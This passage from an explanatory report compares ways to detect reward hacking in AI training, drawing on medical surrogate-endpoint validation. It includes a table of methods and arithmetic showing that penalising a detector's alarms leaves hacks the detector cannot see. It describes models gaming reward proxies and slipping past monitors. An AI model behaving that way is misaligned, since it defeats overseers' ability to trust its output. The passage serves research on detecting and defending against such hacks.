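Medicine has a longer history of testing proxies before relying on them. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict rule that a surrogate endpoint must predict the outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. Patients with the same marker value should therefore face the same risk whether or not they took the treatment. In the invented example about premature heartbeats, untreated people without frequent premature beats had a 3.6 per cent risk of dying. Everyone who took the drug was free of frequent premature beats too, but their risk was about 8.8 per cent, so the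 marker fails the test.

Few markers capture a treatment's whole effect, and statisticians later developed a less demanding approach that compares many trials. A marker passes if the treatments that improve it most also tend to improve the outcome most. Both approaches need trials that have already measured the real outcome, and measuring it can take years.

Reward models need a similar test, because a high correlation with quality across existing answers doesn't show that raising the score will improve the answers. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Landesberg on judges that select the best of four chatbot answers. A judge's overall correlation with the quality labels greatly overstated its value for choosing among answers to the same prompt. The closest equivalent to comparing trials would be to check whether the training runs that raised the proxy most also raised the target most.

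### Warning time, cost and false alarms

| Method | When it can give a warning | Main cost | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a sample | Soon after the target starts to fall | Experts' time | Chance variation over many checks |
| Disagreement between reward models | As soon as an answer exists | Training several models | Models differ but their average is right |
| Unfamiliar inputs or predicted accuracy | As soon as new inputs arrive | Little beyond computing | The model copes well with the new inputs |
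| Questions about the evaluator | About 40 steps ahead in one study | A collection of known hacks | The model understands an exploit but doesn't use it |
| Built distinguishing situations | Before deployment | Guessing the proxy | The test is unclear or unrealistic |
| Comparison with a reference policy | During training in simulation | Human comparisons and repeated training | People misjudge good but unusual behaviour |
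| Validation across trials | Before relying on the marker for a new treatment | Years of outcome data | Too few trials to show a real link |

The cheap methods are most useful for deciding which cases to label. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are hacks, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the legitimate answers. It flags 90 hacks and 495 legitimate answers, so only 15 per cent of the flagged answers are hacks, which is too few to justify rejecting them automatically. But an expert who checks 50 flagged answers will find about eight hacks, compared with an average of 0.5 in a random sample of 50. The expert should also check some answers that the detector passed, because that is the only way to learn what it misses.

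A labelled sample also avoids the main weakness of the cheap methods, which all assume something about how the proxy will fail. Depending on the method, reward models must make different mistakes from one another, changed inputs must leave a distinct trace, or the model's hacks must resemble known ones. A labelled sample requires only that the experts judge the target correctly and that the sample is large enough.

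### When the detector becomes part of training

Once a detector works, developers may want to penalise the model whenever the detector raises an alarm. Suppose a model produces 1,000 hacks and the detector catches 950. The other 50 still receive full reward. If training removes nine-tenths of the hacks that the detector can catch and none of the others, 95 detectable hacks and 50 undetectable ones remain. The same detector now catches 66 per cent of hacks instead of 95 per cent. This share falls further if the undetectable hacks become more common because they are still rewarded.

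When a detector's alarms are penalized in training, the absence of an alarm becomes a proxy for honest work. The two correlate on the answers developers used to test the detector, but training now rewards the absence of an alarm instead of honest work. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty. It also found that simulated detectors with random errors did as well as or better than real ones of similar or higher accuracy. Random errors leave no consistent weakness for training to exploit.

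Developers therefore need at least one measure of the target that has no influence on training. A second detector can fill this role only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Researchers could test this by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at finding the remaining hacks. If all the detectors got worse together, developers would have to go back to labelling samples.
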